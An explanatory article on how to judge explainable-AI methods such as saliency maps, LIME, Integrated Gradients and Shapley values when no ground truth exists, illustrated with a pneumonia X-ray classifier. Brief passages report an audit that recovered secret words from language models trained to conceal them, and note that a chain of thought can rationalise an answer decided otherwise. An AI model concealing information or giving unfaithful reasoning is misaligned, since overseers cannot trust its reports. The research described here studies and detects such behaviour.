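# Evaluating explanations of AI models without ground truth: is the model erratic or the explainer misleading?

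## Models, explainers and the explanations they produce

Explainable AI is the part of machine learning research that develops methods for explaining why a trained system gave a particular output. In a hypothetical example, a hospital uses a classifier, a program that has learned from labelled images to sort new ones, to look for pneumonia on chest X-rays. For one patient it returns a score of 0.9, close to certainty. To find out why, a radiologist runs a second program, which colours in the influential regions of the X-ray. The brightest colour is outside the lungs, on the hospital's tag in the corner of the image.

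The classifier is the *model*, the trained system whose outputs someone wants explained. The second program is the *explainer*, a method that takes a model and an input and returns an *explanation*, here the coloured X-ray. An explanation is a claim about the model, not the patient, so it can be accurate even when the diagnosis is wrong.

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a real counterpart to the tag. The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital and 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health, so the hospital was a good guide to the diagnosis. The researchers trained one network only to identify the hospital an X-ray came from. It was right for more than 99.9% of the images from those two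 systems, and heat maps indicated that it had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the field of view. Separate networks trained to detect pneumonia did exploit differences between hospitals, but the study did not trace this to the token.

### Feature attribution

The coloured X-ray is a *feature attribution*, an explanation that gives each part of the input a number for its contribution to the output. The parts, or features, can be pixels, patches of an image, words, or entries in a patient's record. Features that pushed the output up get positive numbers, and those that pushed it down get negative ones. In an example from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), a model predicts that a patient has flu. In the explanation, the patient's sneezing and headache count towards that prediction, and the lack of fatigue counts against it.

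*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines attribution formally. For a model $f$ and an input $x = (x_1, \ldots, x_n)$, an attribution is a list of numbers $(a_1, \ldots, a_n)$ in which $a_i$ is the contribution of $x_i$ to $f(x)$ relative to a second input $x'$, called the *baseline*. For images, the baseline is often an entirely black picture. The definition includes a baseline because people assign blame by comparison. Someone who holds the tag responsible for the score has in mind some X-ray without the tag. Explainers differ in how they choose the baseline, and some don't use one.

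**The gradient.** The simplest of the common explainers does without it. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a model that just multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. There the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but close to any particular image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it:

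$$S(I) \approx w^T I + b$$

Here $S$ is the score for the class in question, and $w$ is its derivative with respect to each pixel, taken at $I_0$. One backward pass through the network yields all the derivatives. For a colour image, Simonyan and colleagues keep each pixel's largest absolute value across the colour channels, and the resulting picture is a *saliency map*. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still teaches the method but warns that pixel-level maps tend to be noisy.

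A bright pixel on such a map is one where a small change would move the score a lot. The map doesn't show the effect of larger changes. Suppose the tag has pushed the pneumonia score up to a level where it flattens out. Dimming the tag slightly then barely changes the score, so the gradient there is close to zero, even though removing the tag altogether might lower the score.

**LIME.** The explainer that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced makes larger changes and needs no access to the inside of the model. Applied to the X-ray, it works as follows:

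1. LIME divides the image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels and describes it as a row of ones, one for each patch.
2. It produces altered copies by switching a random selection of the ones to zeros. A zero means a patch in plain grey.
3. It runs the model on every copy and records the score.
4. It gives each copy a weight that shrinks with distance from the original, so that lightly altered copies count for more.
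5. It fits a linear model that predicts the recorded scores from the ones and zeros, with a cap on how many patches may have a non-zero coefficient. Those coefficients are the explanation.

If copies without the tag score much lower than copies with it, the tag's patch gets a large coefficient. The fifth step minimises the weighted squared error

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

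where $z$ is an altered copy, $z'$ its row of ones and zeros, $g$ the linear model and $\pi_x(z)$ the weight. The method treats the linear model as a stand-in for the real one in the neighbourhood of this X-ray, and makes no promise about other X-rays. Ribeiro and colleagues name two ways in which the stand-in can fail. A model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro" responds to the tint of the whole image, which no list of present and absent patches can express. And where the model bends sharply even close to the input, no straight line fits it well. A user can check the second problem by measuring how closely the linear model matches the recorded scores.

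**Integrated Gradients.** Sundararajan and colleagues return to the gradient but take it at many points instead of one. Their explainer moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. With a black baseline, this amounts to starting from darkness and turning the X-ray's brightness up little by little. At each step the explainer computes the gradient for every pixel. It then averages these gradients and multiplies the average by the total change in the pixel:

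$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The variable $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. A sum over 20 to 300 steps usually approximates the integral to within 5%. Because the path passes through the region where the score is still rising, the tag can receive credit even if the score is flat at the finished X-ray. The attributions add up exactly to $f(x) - f(x')$. If the black image scores 0 and the X-ray 0.9, the pixels' attributions sum to 0.9. Sundararajan and colleagues derived the method from axioms, properties stated in advance that an explainer must satisfy for every model.

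"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" recommends a baseline that scores near zero and contains no signal. For images this can be a black picture, and for text a vector of zeros, which corresponds to no actual text. The choice of baseline affects the attributions through the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$. With a black baseline, a pixel that is already black in the X-ray gets an attribution of exactly zero, however the network uses its blackness. Air-filled lung is dark on an ordinary X-ray and a metal tag is bright, so a black baseline gives the tag a factor of larger magnitude than the lung, and a white baseline would do the opposite.

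**Shapley values** come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players who produced it. In an explanation, the features are the players and the model's output is the payoff. A feature's Shapley value is how much the output changes when that feature is added, averaged over every order in which the features could be added one at a time.

Say the X-ray has only two features that matter, the tag and a shadow on the lung, and that the model scores 0.1 with neither, 0.3 with the shadow alone, 0.6 with the tag alone and 0.9 with both. If the tag arrives first it adds 0.5, and if it arrives second it adds 0.6, so its Shapley value is 0.55. The shadow adds 0.2 or 0.3, which averages to 0.25. Together they account for 0.8, the whole distance from 0.1 to 0.9. For a set $N$ of $n$ features, with $v(S)$ for the output when only the features in $S$ are present, the general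 formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before feature $i$.

Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so $v(S)$ needs a definition. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, define it as the model's expected output given the features in $S$. Their framework, SHAP, starts from the average prediction, which is the best guess without any information about the patient, and divides the difference between that average and the actual output among the features. Exact calculation is infeasible for most inputs because the number of subsets doubles with every added feature. Practical versions sample the subsets and often fill in the absent features as though they were independent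 of the present ones. One version, Kernel SHAP, fits a weighted linear model to the scores of altered inputs, as LIME does. Lundberg and Lee proved that one particular choice of weights makes the coefficients equal the Shapley values, and that LIME's default weights do not.

Two of these explainers, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley calculation, can disagree even when both are computed correctly. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed Integrated Gradients, give the example of a model that returns the smaller of two numbers. Between a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), the output rises from 0 to 1. The first number is the smaller one all along the straight path between them, so Integrated Gradients credits it with the entire rise. In the Shapley calculation, the output rises only when the second of the two numbers is added, whichever that is, so each gets half the credit. Sundararajan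 and colleagues consider the preference for one answer over the other "somewhat subjective". A feature's "contribution" is therefore not a single quantity until someone specifies the comparison used to measure it.

### Explanations of language models

Feature attribution can also be applied to language models, with tokens (words or pieces of words) in place of pixels. In the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) calls these attributions highlight explanations and discusses them alongside two forms of explanation written as running text.

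The more obvious of the two is the model's own stated reasons. A user asks a question, and the model answers and then explains why it gave that answer. The same network is both model and explainer, but the two roles are distinct. The network first computes the answer, then generates the explanation as more text, based on both the question and the answer.

In a *chain of thought*, the order is reversed. The model writes out intermediate steps, then generates an answer from the question and those steps. The technique came into use because it improves performance on arithmetic and other multi-step problems, and its value as an explanation was a by-product. Because the steps come first, they can influence the answer, which an explanation written afterwards cannot do. However, Sun notes that a coherent chain of thought may still rationalise an answer that other factors decided.

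Other explainers, called *activation-reading tools*, interpret a model's internal numerical states instead of the text it writes. As a language model processes a text, each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, called an *activation*. One established tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks an activation down into a weighted combination of vectors from a learned dictionary. Researchers then label the vectors by looking at the texts on which they appear. Some newer tools produce English directly. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes one such tool, Activation Oracles, as language models that take another model's activation as input and have learned to answer arbitrary questions about it.

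*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes the two halves of a *natural language autoencoder*, a design that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published in 2026. The first half, the verbaliser, is a copy of the model under study. It receives an activation in place of the numbers for a word and writes a description in English. The second half, the reconstructor, sees only that description and tries to rebuild the original activation. Both halves first go through supervised training on activations paired with summaries that Anthropic's model Claude wrote of the preceding text, and are then trained together. For instance, *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) took activations from layer 24 of the language model Qwen3-8B and gave the verbaliser a higher reward when the squared error of the reconstruction was smaller. This reward does not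 directly measure whether the description is true.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is *faithful* if it accurately describes how the model produces its output. It is *plausible* if it convinces a person, whether or not it is faithful. The distinction is older than these terms, but *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines both and criticizes many researchers for conflating them.

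The X-ray example shows how an explanation can be plausible but false. Suppose the hospital's software explains this patient's result with the sentence "The score rests entirely on a shadow in the left lung." A radiologist who finds the shadow has every reason to be satisfied, because a colleague would have pointed to it too. But in the scores given above, removing the coloured tag lowers the model's score from 0.9 to 0.3. The shadow is a good reason to diagnose pneumonia, but the sentence is wrong about why this model did so. An explanation that cited the tag would look absurd to a radiologist, yet it would be a mostly correct account of this model.

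Some explainers are inherently prone to the first kind of error. Jacovi and Goldberg point to text generators that learn from explanations written by people. Such a generator learns to write what a person would say in support of the output, and nothing in its training ties the text to the model's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg also describe a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes reflects the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome in this case, because nothing would prompt the judge to doubt it.

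### What people use explanations for

Developers use explanations to debug models. Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a network that predicts the activity of molecules and found that several atoms in one molecule received identical attributions, although they were bonded to different neighbours. The attributions looked wrong, but they accurately reflected a flaw in the network, whose architecture did not fully combine the features of atoms with those of atom pairs and so treated atoms of the same type with the same kinds of bonds identically.

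Ribeiro and colleagues ran a similar test with people. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten students trusted the model before seeing LIME's explanations, and three did afterwards. The number who mentioned snow as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25. The same students answered both times, so a second look at the pictures may account for some of the shift.

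People affected by a model's output need explanations for a different reason: to contest it. The defendant in Jacovi and Goldberg's case would want to argue that a factor behind the prediction is mistaken or should not have been used. To do that, the defendant has to know which factors the model relied on. A defendant who gets a false explanation will end up rebutting a factor that didn't affect the prediction.

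Auditors examine a finished model for behaviour that its accuracy figures don't reveal. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks in the same way as the many groups then reporting that they could detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. The networks lost about half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. Saliency maps frequently highlighted the markers that label the patient's left or right side, which differed in style between the sources of the positive and the negative images. To test whether the markers affected the predictions, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative image. The predicted odds of COVID-19 moved with the marker, and changed significantly more than when they swapped random patches of the same size.

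Audits of language models look for what a model will not disclose when asked. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a small-scale audit of models that conceal a secret word. The researchers subtracted each original model's activations from those of the version that conceals the word, then had a natural language autoencoder describe the difference. They recovered the word for most of the models.

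## What a correct explanation would be

A *ground truth explanation* is a correct account of why the model gave its output, which someone could use to score an explainer. It might be the evidence a person marks in the input, the rule that generated the data, how the model's output depends on its input, or the model's internal mechanism. These candidates lead to different explanations for the X-ray with the hospital's tag.

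### What a person marks

Researchers who work on text models most often score explanations by comparing them with human annotations, according to *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022). The paper's case study uses HotpotQA, a collection of 113,000 questions about Wikipedia articles. A system has to return an answer and the sentences that support it, and its explanation scores well if those sentences overlap with the ones annotators chose.

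A system can get a high overlap even if its answer has nothing to do with the sentences. Schuff and colleagues built an artificial example that pairs the annotators' own sentences with an answer picked at random from the text, so the overlap is perfect by construction. They also describe a thought experiment that keeps a convincing explanation but replaces the system behind it with one that reaches its outputs in another way. The explanation is just as convincing but no longer faithful.

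In the X-ray example, the radiologist annotating the image outlines the shadow on the lung, but the model relies more on the tag. An explainer that colours the tag brightest therefore scores poorly even though it describes the model well, while one that colours the lungs on every X-ray scores well whichever model it is explaining. Sundararajan and colleagues raise a related objection to scoring attributions by how much of them falls inside a box drawn around the object in a photograph, because the surroundings may also contribute to the prediction. In their picture of a cabbage butterfly, Integrated Gradients also picked out pixels on the leaf.

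Overlap with annotations may be a poor measure of plausibility. Schuff and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate the outputs of ten real HotpotQA systems and five artificial ones, and the overlap scores correlated poorly with the ratings.

### The rule that generated the data

Researchers who simulate their data know which features determine the label. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes this ground truth about the data from ground truth about the model, because a model can learn something other than the rule that determines the label. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car classifier. The car's body determines the label, but if the training photographs of cars also tend to show highways, nothing in ordinary training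 stops the model from relying on the highway.

The tag in the X-ray example plays the same role as the highway. Pneumonia causes the shadow, but a technician adds the tag, so an explanation that followed the generating rule would name only the shadow. That explanation would be wrong about this model because the model uses the tag.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) proposes the weaker requirement that any feature an explainer highlights must have a statistical relationship to the label. The tag meets this requirement because one hospital had far more pneumonia than the other. A *suppressor variable* fails it because it has no relationship to the label by itself, though it improves the prediction in combination with other features.

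Suppose the brightness of the lung is $s + e$, where $s$ is the effect of the disease and $e$ the exposure of the whole image. A blank corner of the image shows only the exposure, at a third of the strength, so its brightness is $e/3$. If sick and healthy patients get the same range of exposures, the corner alone reveals nothing about who is sick. Yet the best model uses it:

$$f = \text{lung} - 3 \times \text{corner} = (s + e) - e = s$$

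For a patient with $s = 1$ and $e = 5$, and a baseline of zero, the lung contributes 6 and the corner contributes −5. This attribution is correct for $f$, but it looks absurd to a radiologist because an empty corner counts almost as heavily as the lung. An explanation can therefore look strange even when the model is sound and the explainer is faithful.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) analyses a minimal problem of this type, with two features and correlated noise, and shows that the suppressor's weight can be more than twice the other feature's. In the simulations of the 2021 paper, various explainers attributed importance to suppressors. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) concludes that experts cannot straightforwardly use such attributions to judge whether a model is correct. This follows if the expert checks whether the highlighted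 features are related to the disease, but it doesn't follow that the attribution misdescribes the model. The mistake comes later, when the expert infers from the model's use of the corner that the corner is a sign of pneumonia. *Scrutinizing XAI* concedes that the effect of suppressors in practice is hard to estimate and may differ considerably between domains.

### True to the model or true to the data

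The same conflict between model and data arises when the Shapley calculation has to define the model's output with some features absent. Lundberg and Lee's *observational* definition averages the output over cases that share the known features. The *interventional* definition fixes the known features and fills in the rest from the whole population, which breaks any correlation between the two groups of features.

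For example, a model might output 1 if the tag is present and 0 if it isn't, ignoring the lung. Half of all X-rays have the tag, but 80% of those with a shadow do. For a patient with both, the expected output is 0.5 before either feature is known. Under the interventional definition, learning of the shadow leaves it at 0.5, so the shadow's Shapley value is 0 and the tag's is 0.5. Under the observational definition, learning of the shadow raises the expected output to 0.8. The shadow then adds 0.3 if it is learned first and nothing if it is learned second. The tag's Shapley value is therefore 0.35, and the shadow's is 0.15 even though the model doesn't use the shadow.

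In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) found the same effect in real records. They trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality for 25,535 people from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. Interventional Shapley values gave body mass index no credit, while observational ones gave it some because it correlates with the inputs. This can be useful because it may show that a model depends indirectly on a sensitive feature its developers left out. The interventional definition also has a weakness, because breaking the correlations can mean running the model on combinations of features that no real case has.

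Chen and colleagues argue that the right definition depends on the application, and tested both in two settings:

- **Loans.** They trained a model to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and moved up to ten of them to the average in that order. The predicted odds of default fell much further when they followed the interventional ranking. A rejected applicant who followed the observational one would spend effort on features that the model doesn't use.
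- **Genes.** They took real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 of them plus noise. They then fitted a model that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes, because it also gave credit to genes that the model had passed over.

These results partly reflect how each test measured success. The loan test changed the model's inputs and watched its output, which favours attributions that are true to the model. The gene test counted how many genes from the generating rule the attributions found. Chen and colleagues also found that interventional values were better at finding the right genes with a different type of linear model, which spreads its weights over correlated genes. That improvement came from changing the model, not the explainer. They call being true to the model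 the best choice for most uses of explainable AI, but *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice as a source of controversy. However, only facts about the model are relevant to whether an explainer has misreported it.

### The model's outputs and its mechanism

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues define ground truth by how the model's output responds to changes in its input. The importance of a component is the drop in output when someone removes it:

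$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j)$$

Here $x \setminus S_j$ is the input with component $j$ altered according to a fixed rule. For the X-ray, removing the tag lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.3 and removing the shadow lowers it to 0.6, so the tag's importance is 0.6 and the shadow's is 0.3. The Shapley values for the same model were 0.55 for the tag and 0.25 for the shadow. The two pairs of numbers differ because they summarize the model's scores in different ways.

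A full table of scores would avoid the choice of summary, but an image with 20 patches would need 1,048,576 entries, one for each combination of present and absent patches. The scores would also depend on what replaces the absent patches. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues note that any replacement may introduce artefacts in natural data, so they use synthetic inputs from which parts can be removed cleanly.

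Even a complete record of outputs would leave open how the model computes them. Consider two small networks that both return the smaller of two numbers $a$ and $b$:

$$A = a - \max(0,\, a - b) \qquad\qquad B = b - \max(0,\, b - a)$$

Given 1 and 3, network A starts from 1 and subtracts nothing, while network B starts from 3 and subtracts 2. The two networks give the same output for every possible input, so no experiment on inputs and outputs can tell them apart.

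Sundararajan and colleagues hold that an attribution should be the same for both networks, because training can produce either set of weights depending on where it started. They call this requirement *implementation invariance*. It is sensible for someone who wants to know which inputs mattered, but it doesn't help an engineer who plans to edit the network. Disabling the unit that computes $\max(0, a - b)$ breaks A and doesn't affect B, so the engineer needs an explanation of the mechanism, and a correct explanation of A's mechanism is false of B.

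### Would a ground truth make the explainer unnecessary?

Suppose the researchers settle on one of these definitions. Rahnama (2023), in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, argues that they still face a contradiction. The argument runs as follows:

1. To score an explanation directly, an evaluator needs the true importance of each feature for this output of this model.
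2. That information has to come from the model itself.
3. People use explainers on a model because they cannot extract such information from it. This is what they mean by calling it a black box.
4. If the evaluator can extract the true importances after all, the model is not a black box and nobody needs the explainer.
5. If the evaluator cannot, there is nothing to score the explanation against.

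Rahnama concludes, more cautiously than the argument might suggest, that direct scoring is "challenging, if not impossible." He infers that every practical evaluation must rest on some further assumption.

The fourth step is the weak one because it treats access to the truth as all or nothing. An evaluator might be able to obtain it for a few cases but not for thousands. With 20 patches, an exact Shapley calculation takes about a million runs of the model for each image. A laboratory could do that for a handful of X-rays and check a fast approximate explainer against the results, but would still need the fast explainer for the rest. This check would show how well the explainer approximates the Shapley values, but not whether those were the right thing to compute. Experimenters can also get around the fourth step by testing explainers on models whose workings they already know, though the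 results then have to carry over to ordinary models.

A more general objection is that an evaluator can check a single claim without having the whole explanation. Running the model twice, with and without the tag, is enough to refute the hospital software's claim that the score rests entirely on the shadow. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee similarly checked a claim by swapping the side markers between COVID-19 X-rays. The explainer had helped by suggesting where to look. Finding the important patch among all the combinations can take a very large number of runs, while testing a patch already named takes few. Having a ground truth for one claim therefore doesn't remove the need for the explainer that proposed it.

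Such checks are better at refuting explanations than at confirming them. If the score falls when the tag disappears, the tag affects the output in that comparison. The result doesn't show whether the other features in the explanation matter or how the tag combines with the shadow. The check also depends on the model processing the altered X-ray as it would a normal one.

### When there is more than one right answer

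Rahnama assumes that a model has one set of true importances. The function $f(x_1, x_2) = \min(x_1, x_2)$, which networks A and B compute, is a simple counterexample, because Integrated Gradients and the Shapley calculation divide the credit differently when the baseline is again (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3).

On the straight path $(\alpha, 3\alpha)$ that Integrated Gradients follows, the output equals the first number, so its derivative is 1 with respect to $x_1$ and 0 with respect to $x_2$:

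$$\text{IG}_1 = (1 - 0)\int_0^1 1 \, d\alpha = 1 \qquad\qquad \text{IG}_2 = (3 - 0)\int_0^1 0 \, d\alpha = 0$$

The Shapley calculation uses only the corners of the rectangle between baseline and input. With neither number switched on, the output is $\min(0, 0) = 0$. With only the first it is $\min(1, 0) = 0$, with only the second it is $\min(0, 3) = 0$, and with both it is 1. Whichever number comes second brings the whole increase:

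$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(0 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0) = \tfrac{1}{2} \qquad\qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(0 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The results (1, 0) and (½, ½) each add up to the change in output. Removing one number at a time gives a different result, (1, 1), because removing either one reduces the output to 0.

Each answer is useful for some purposes and misleading for others. (1, 0) is the better guide for someone who wants a higher output, because they should raise the first number; raising the second from 3 to 4 does nothing. But it misleads someone who wants to know whether the output would survive the loss of the second number. It would not, and an attribution of zero suggests that it would.

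Accounts of a mechanism can have the same problem. Suppose a network C contains both A and B and outputs the larger of their results. The results are always equal, so C also returns the smaller of the two input numbers. A researcher looks for the smallest part of C that reproduces its behaviour on inputs of zero or more. If the researcher replaces either A's or B's result with zero, the other still produces the right output. Two explanations therefore pass the test, one in which the network starts from the first number and one in which it starts from the second.

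Statisticians call a quantity *non-identifiable* when more than one value of it fits the available evidence and more evidence of the same kind would not help. The smallest sufficient part of C is non-identifiable even though the researcher knows every weight. A complete account would list both halves, but requiring completeness changes the criterion. The example shows only that full access to a network does not guarantee a unique explanation. Researchers would have to measure how often trained networks contain such duplicates.

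### Disagreement in practice

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who worked with explainers. Of these, 22 almost always applied several explainers to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Twenty-four thought the raw numbers from different explainers couldn't be compared. They looked instead at which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each one pushed the output up or down.

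The researchers turned these habits into measures. *Feature agreement* is the share of features that two explanations have in common among their top $k$:

$$\frac{|\text{top}_k(E_a) \cap \text{top}_k(E_b)|}{k}$$

*Rank agreement* is stricter because it counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists. The comparison covered six explainers: LIME, Kernel SHAP, the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, Integrated Gradients, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input.

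For a network that classified news articles by topic, the researchers compared the top 11 words from each explainer. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of explainers, meaning that over 90% of the positions did not match. Feature agreement was somewhat higher on a dataset of criminal defendants with seven features each, but the researchers compared the top five features, and any two lists of five out of seven must share at least three. For 10 of the 15 pairs of explainers, the two feature rankings were negatively correlated for multiple defendants.

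The results for photographs varied most. LIME and Kernel SHAP, which both work on patches, produced rankings with a correlation of 0.90. The rankings from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which work on pixels, had a correlation of 0.001. The agreement between LIME and Kernel SHAP does not show that they are right, because both fit a linear model to the network's scores for copies of the photograph with missing patches, and would tend to agree even if that procedure misdescribed the network.

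Krishna and colleagues also showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which one they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite explainer, or did not know how to decide.

### Specifying the question

Much of this disagreement may be harmless. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods that divide an output among the features, Sarpong and Commey (2026) say the question of which explainer is correct is usually ill-posed. They illustrate this with $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives each feature ½. With a baseline of (1, 0), it gives the first feature 0 and the second 1, because only the second differs from its baseline value. Both answers are correct for their baselines, even though the model, input and explainer are the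 same.

They state that a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that both explainers use the same baseline, definition of an absent feature, path and way of altering inputs. Before treating a conflict as real, they recommend checking that both explainers address the same output and the same units, such as pixels or patches, then comparing their definitions of absence and their baselines, and then measuring the sampling error. By this standard, many of the conflicts that Krishna and colleagues recorded are not contradictions. The plain gradient measures the effect of a tiny change and Kernel SHAP measures the effect of leaving features out, so there was no reason to expect the same ranking.

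This reply explains the conflicts without telling a user which answer to act on. In the $\min$ example, both explainers explain the same output from the same baseline and differ only in the route from baseline to input. A defendant who wants to contest a risk score has no reason to prefer a straight line to an average over orderings. The defendant wants to know what would have changed the score, and someone still has to translate that question into a baseline and a set of permitted changes. Even when the question is precise, two explainers with identical specifications can both be wrong because they share a flaw, such as testing the model on altered inputs unlike any in its training data.

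The reply also covers only explanations that give one number per feature, and Sarpong and Commey's survey excludes accounts of a model's mechanism. When a language model writes that it chose an answer because of a phrase in the question, it doesn't specify a baseline or define what the phrase's absence would mean. An evaluator has to supply both before the claim is definite enough to be true or false, and two evaluators who choose differently can disagree about whether it is true.

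## Telling a model's fault from an explainer's fault

The radiologist who finds the hospital's tag coloured in has seen only the explanation, $e = E(f, x)$, which an explainer $E$ produces for a model $f$ and an input $x$. If $e$ is surprising, the cause may lie in $f$ or in $E$. The classifier may rely on the tag, in which case the explainer has worked properly and exposed a fault in the model. Or the classifier may rely on the lung, and the explainer has coloured the wrong patch. The coloured X-ray could look the same in both cases.

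In the earlier example, the scores of 0.9 with the tag and 0.3 without it showed whether the model or the explainer was at fault, but they came from running the model again, not from the explainer's picture. Both faults can also occur together. For instance, the classifier may rely on the exposure of the whole image while the explainer colours the tag only because it is bright. As suppressor variables show, a strange explanation can also come from a sound model and a faithful explainer.

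### From two possible causes to three

Sundararajan and colleagues say they derived Integrated Gradients from axioms instead of relying on experiments because of this ambiguity. They considered an earlier test that randomly varies the brightness of the pixels with the highest attributions and records how far the model's score drops. Good attributions should produce a large drop. But the altered photograph may look unnatural, and the score could drop simply because the training data contained nothing like it. A misleading result could therefore come from the altered input, as well as from the model or the explainer. They report that every experimental test they could think of failed to separate these three causes. They worried less about linear and logistic models, which are simple enough that removing a feature doesn't cause strange interactions.

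Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, called this problem the non-identifiability of the "source of error" and considered it a central obstacle to designing attribution methods. In their view, one cannot tell whether a heat map that looks wrong is an artefact of the method or the result of poor representations in the network. They responded by designing a new explainer, which sets a feature to a chosen value and measures the average effect on the output while the other features vary.

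In their argument, Chattopadhyay and colleagues use a simple model, $f(a, b) = ab$, with a baseline of (2, 2). Integrated Gradients credits $a$ with about 3.5 for the input (3, 5) and about 51 for (3, 100), although $a$ rises from 2 to 3 both times. They call this misleading. But raising $a$ from 2 to 3 adds 5 to the output when $b$ is 5 and 100 when $b$ is 100, so the larger attribution is defensible too. Knowing exactly how the model works therefore doesn't settle what the explainer should have reported.

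Mucsányi and colleagues claim only that nobody can tell from a single visual inspection whether an explainer has failed or has exposed a bug in the model. It would also be too strong to say that no evidence of any kind could settle the question. More heat maps from the same explainer may not help, because the same error could recur in all of them. A different kind of evidence might help, such as the model's score after someone swaps the tag.

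Rahnama named the *blame problem* and extended it from strange-looking explanations to poor results in tests of explainers. In one example, LIME correctly marks a bird's body as important, but when a tester blanks out the body, the network still predicts a bird. The tester concludes that LIME was wrong. Rahnama blames the network instead, because its prediction for the altered photograph was unreliable. This verdict depends on assuming that LIME was right, which a real tester wouldn't know. The odd prediction may also be the tester's fault rather than the network's, since nobody trained the network on birds without bodies.

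Rahnama finds that it is hard to tell a model's fault from an explainer's in every kind of test except those on models simple enough to read. Tests that use synthetic data or randomised models have the same problem. In tests with human participants, the participants may also be at fault, since someone who fails to predict a model's output from an explanation may have received a bad explanation or may not understand the task.

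### How much a surprising explanation proves

Despite this ambiguity, a surprising explanation can still be evidence about the model. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the explainer is wrong, as an example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose there are 1,000 pneumonia classifiers like the hospital's, and 10% of them, or 100, rely on the tag. The explainer flags the tag, meaning that it colours it brightest, for 80% of those 100. It also flags the tag for 30% of the 900 classifiers that don't use it. That makes 80 correct flags and 270 false ones, so a flagged classifier relies on the tag with a probability of 80/350, or 23%. With $R$ for reliance on the tag and $F$ for a flag, the calculation is

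$$P(R \mid F) = \frac{P(F \mid R)\,P(R)}{P(F \mid R)\,P(R) + P(F \mid \text{not } R)\,P(\text{not } R)} = \frac{0.8 \times 0.1}{0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.9} \approx 0.23$$

If the false-alarm rate is 5% instead of 30%, there are only 45 false flags, and the probability rises to 80/125, or 64%. The radiologist would see the same coloured X-ray at either rate, but the fault is probably the model's at 5% and the explainer's at 30%.

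With these numbers, a flag is more likely to be right than wrong if the false-alarm rate falls below about 9%. Better detection helps much less. An explainer that flagged all 100 faulty classifiers, but still 30% of the others, would raise the probability that a flag is right only from 23% to 27%. This probability also depends on the share of faulty models. If half of the classifiers relied on the tag, about 73% of the original explainer's flags would be right, even with its 30% false-alarm rate.

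Explanations don't show any of these rates, so to measure them, researchers need models for which they already know whether the tag matters. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) built such models in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. One task was to estimate a patient's age category from a hand X-ray. The researchers pasted a hospital tag onto the training images of every prepubescent child, which produced a model that relied on the tag. They also trained models that did not rely on it, and checked both kinds by adding the tag to new images.

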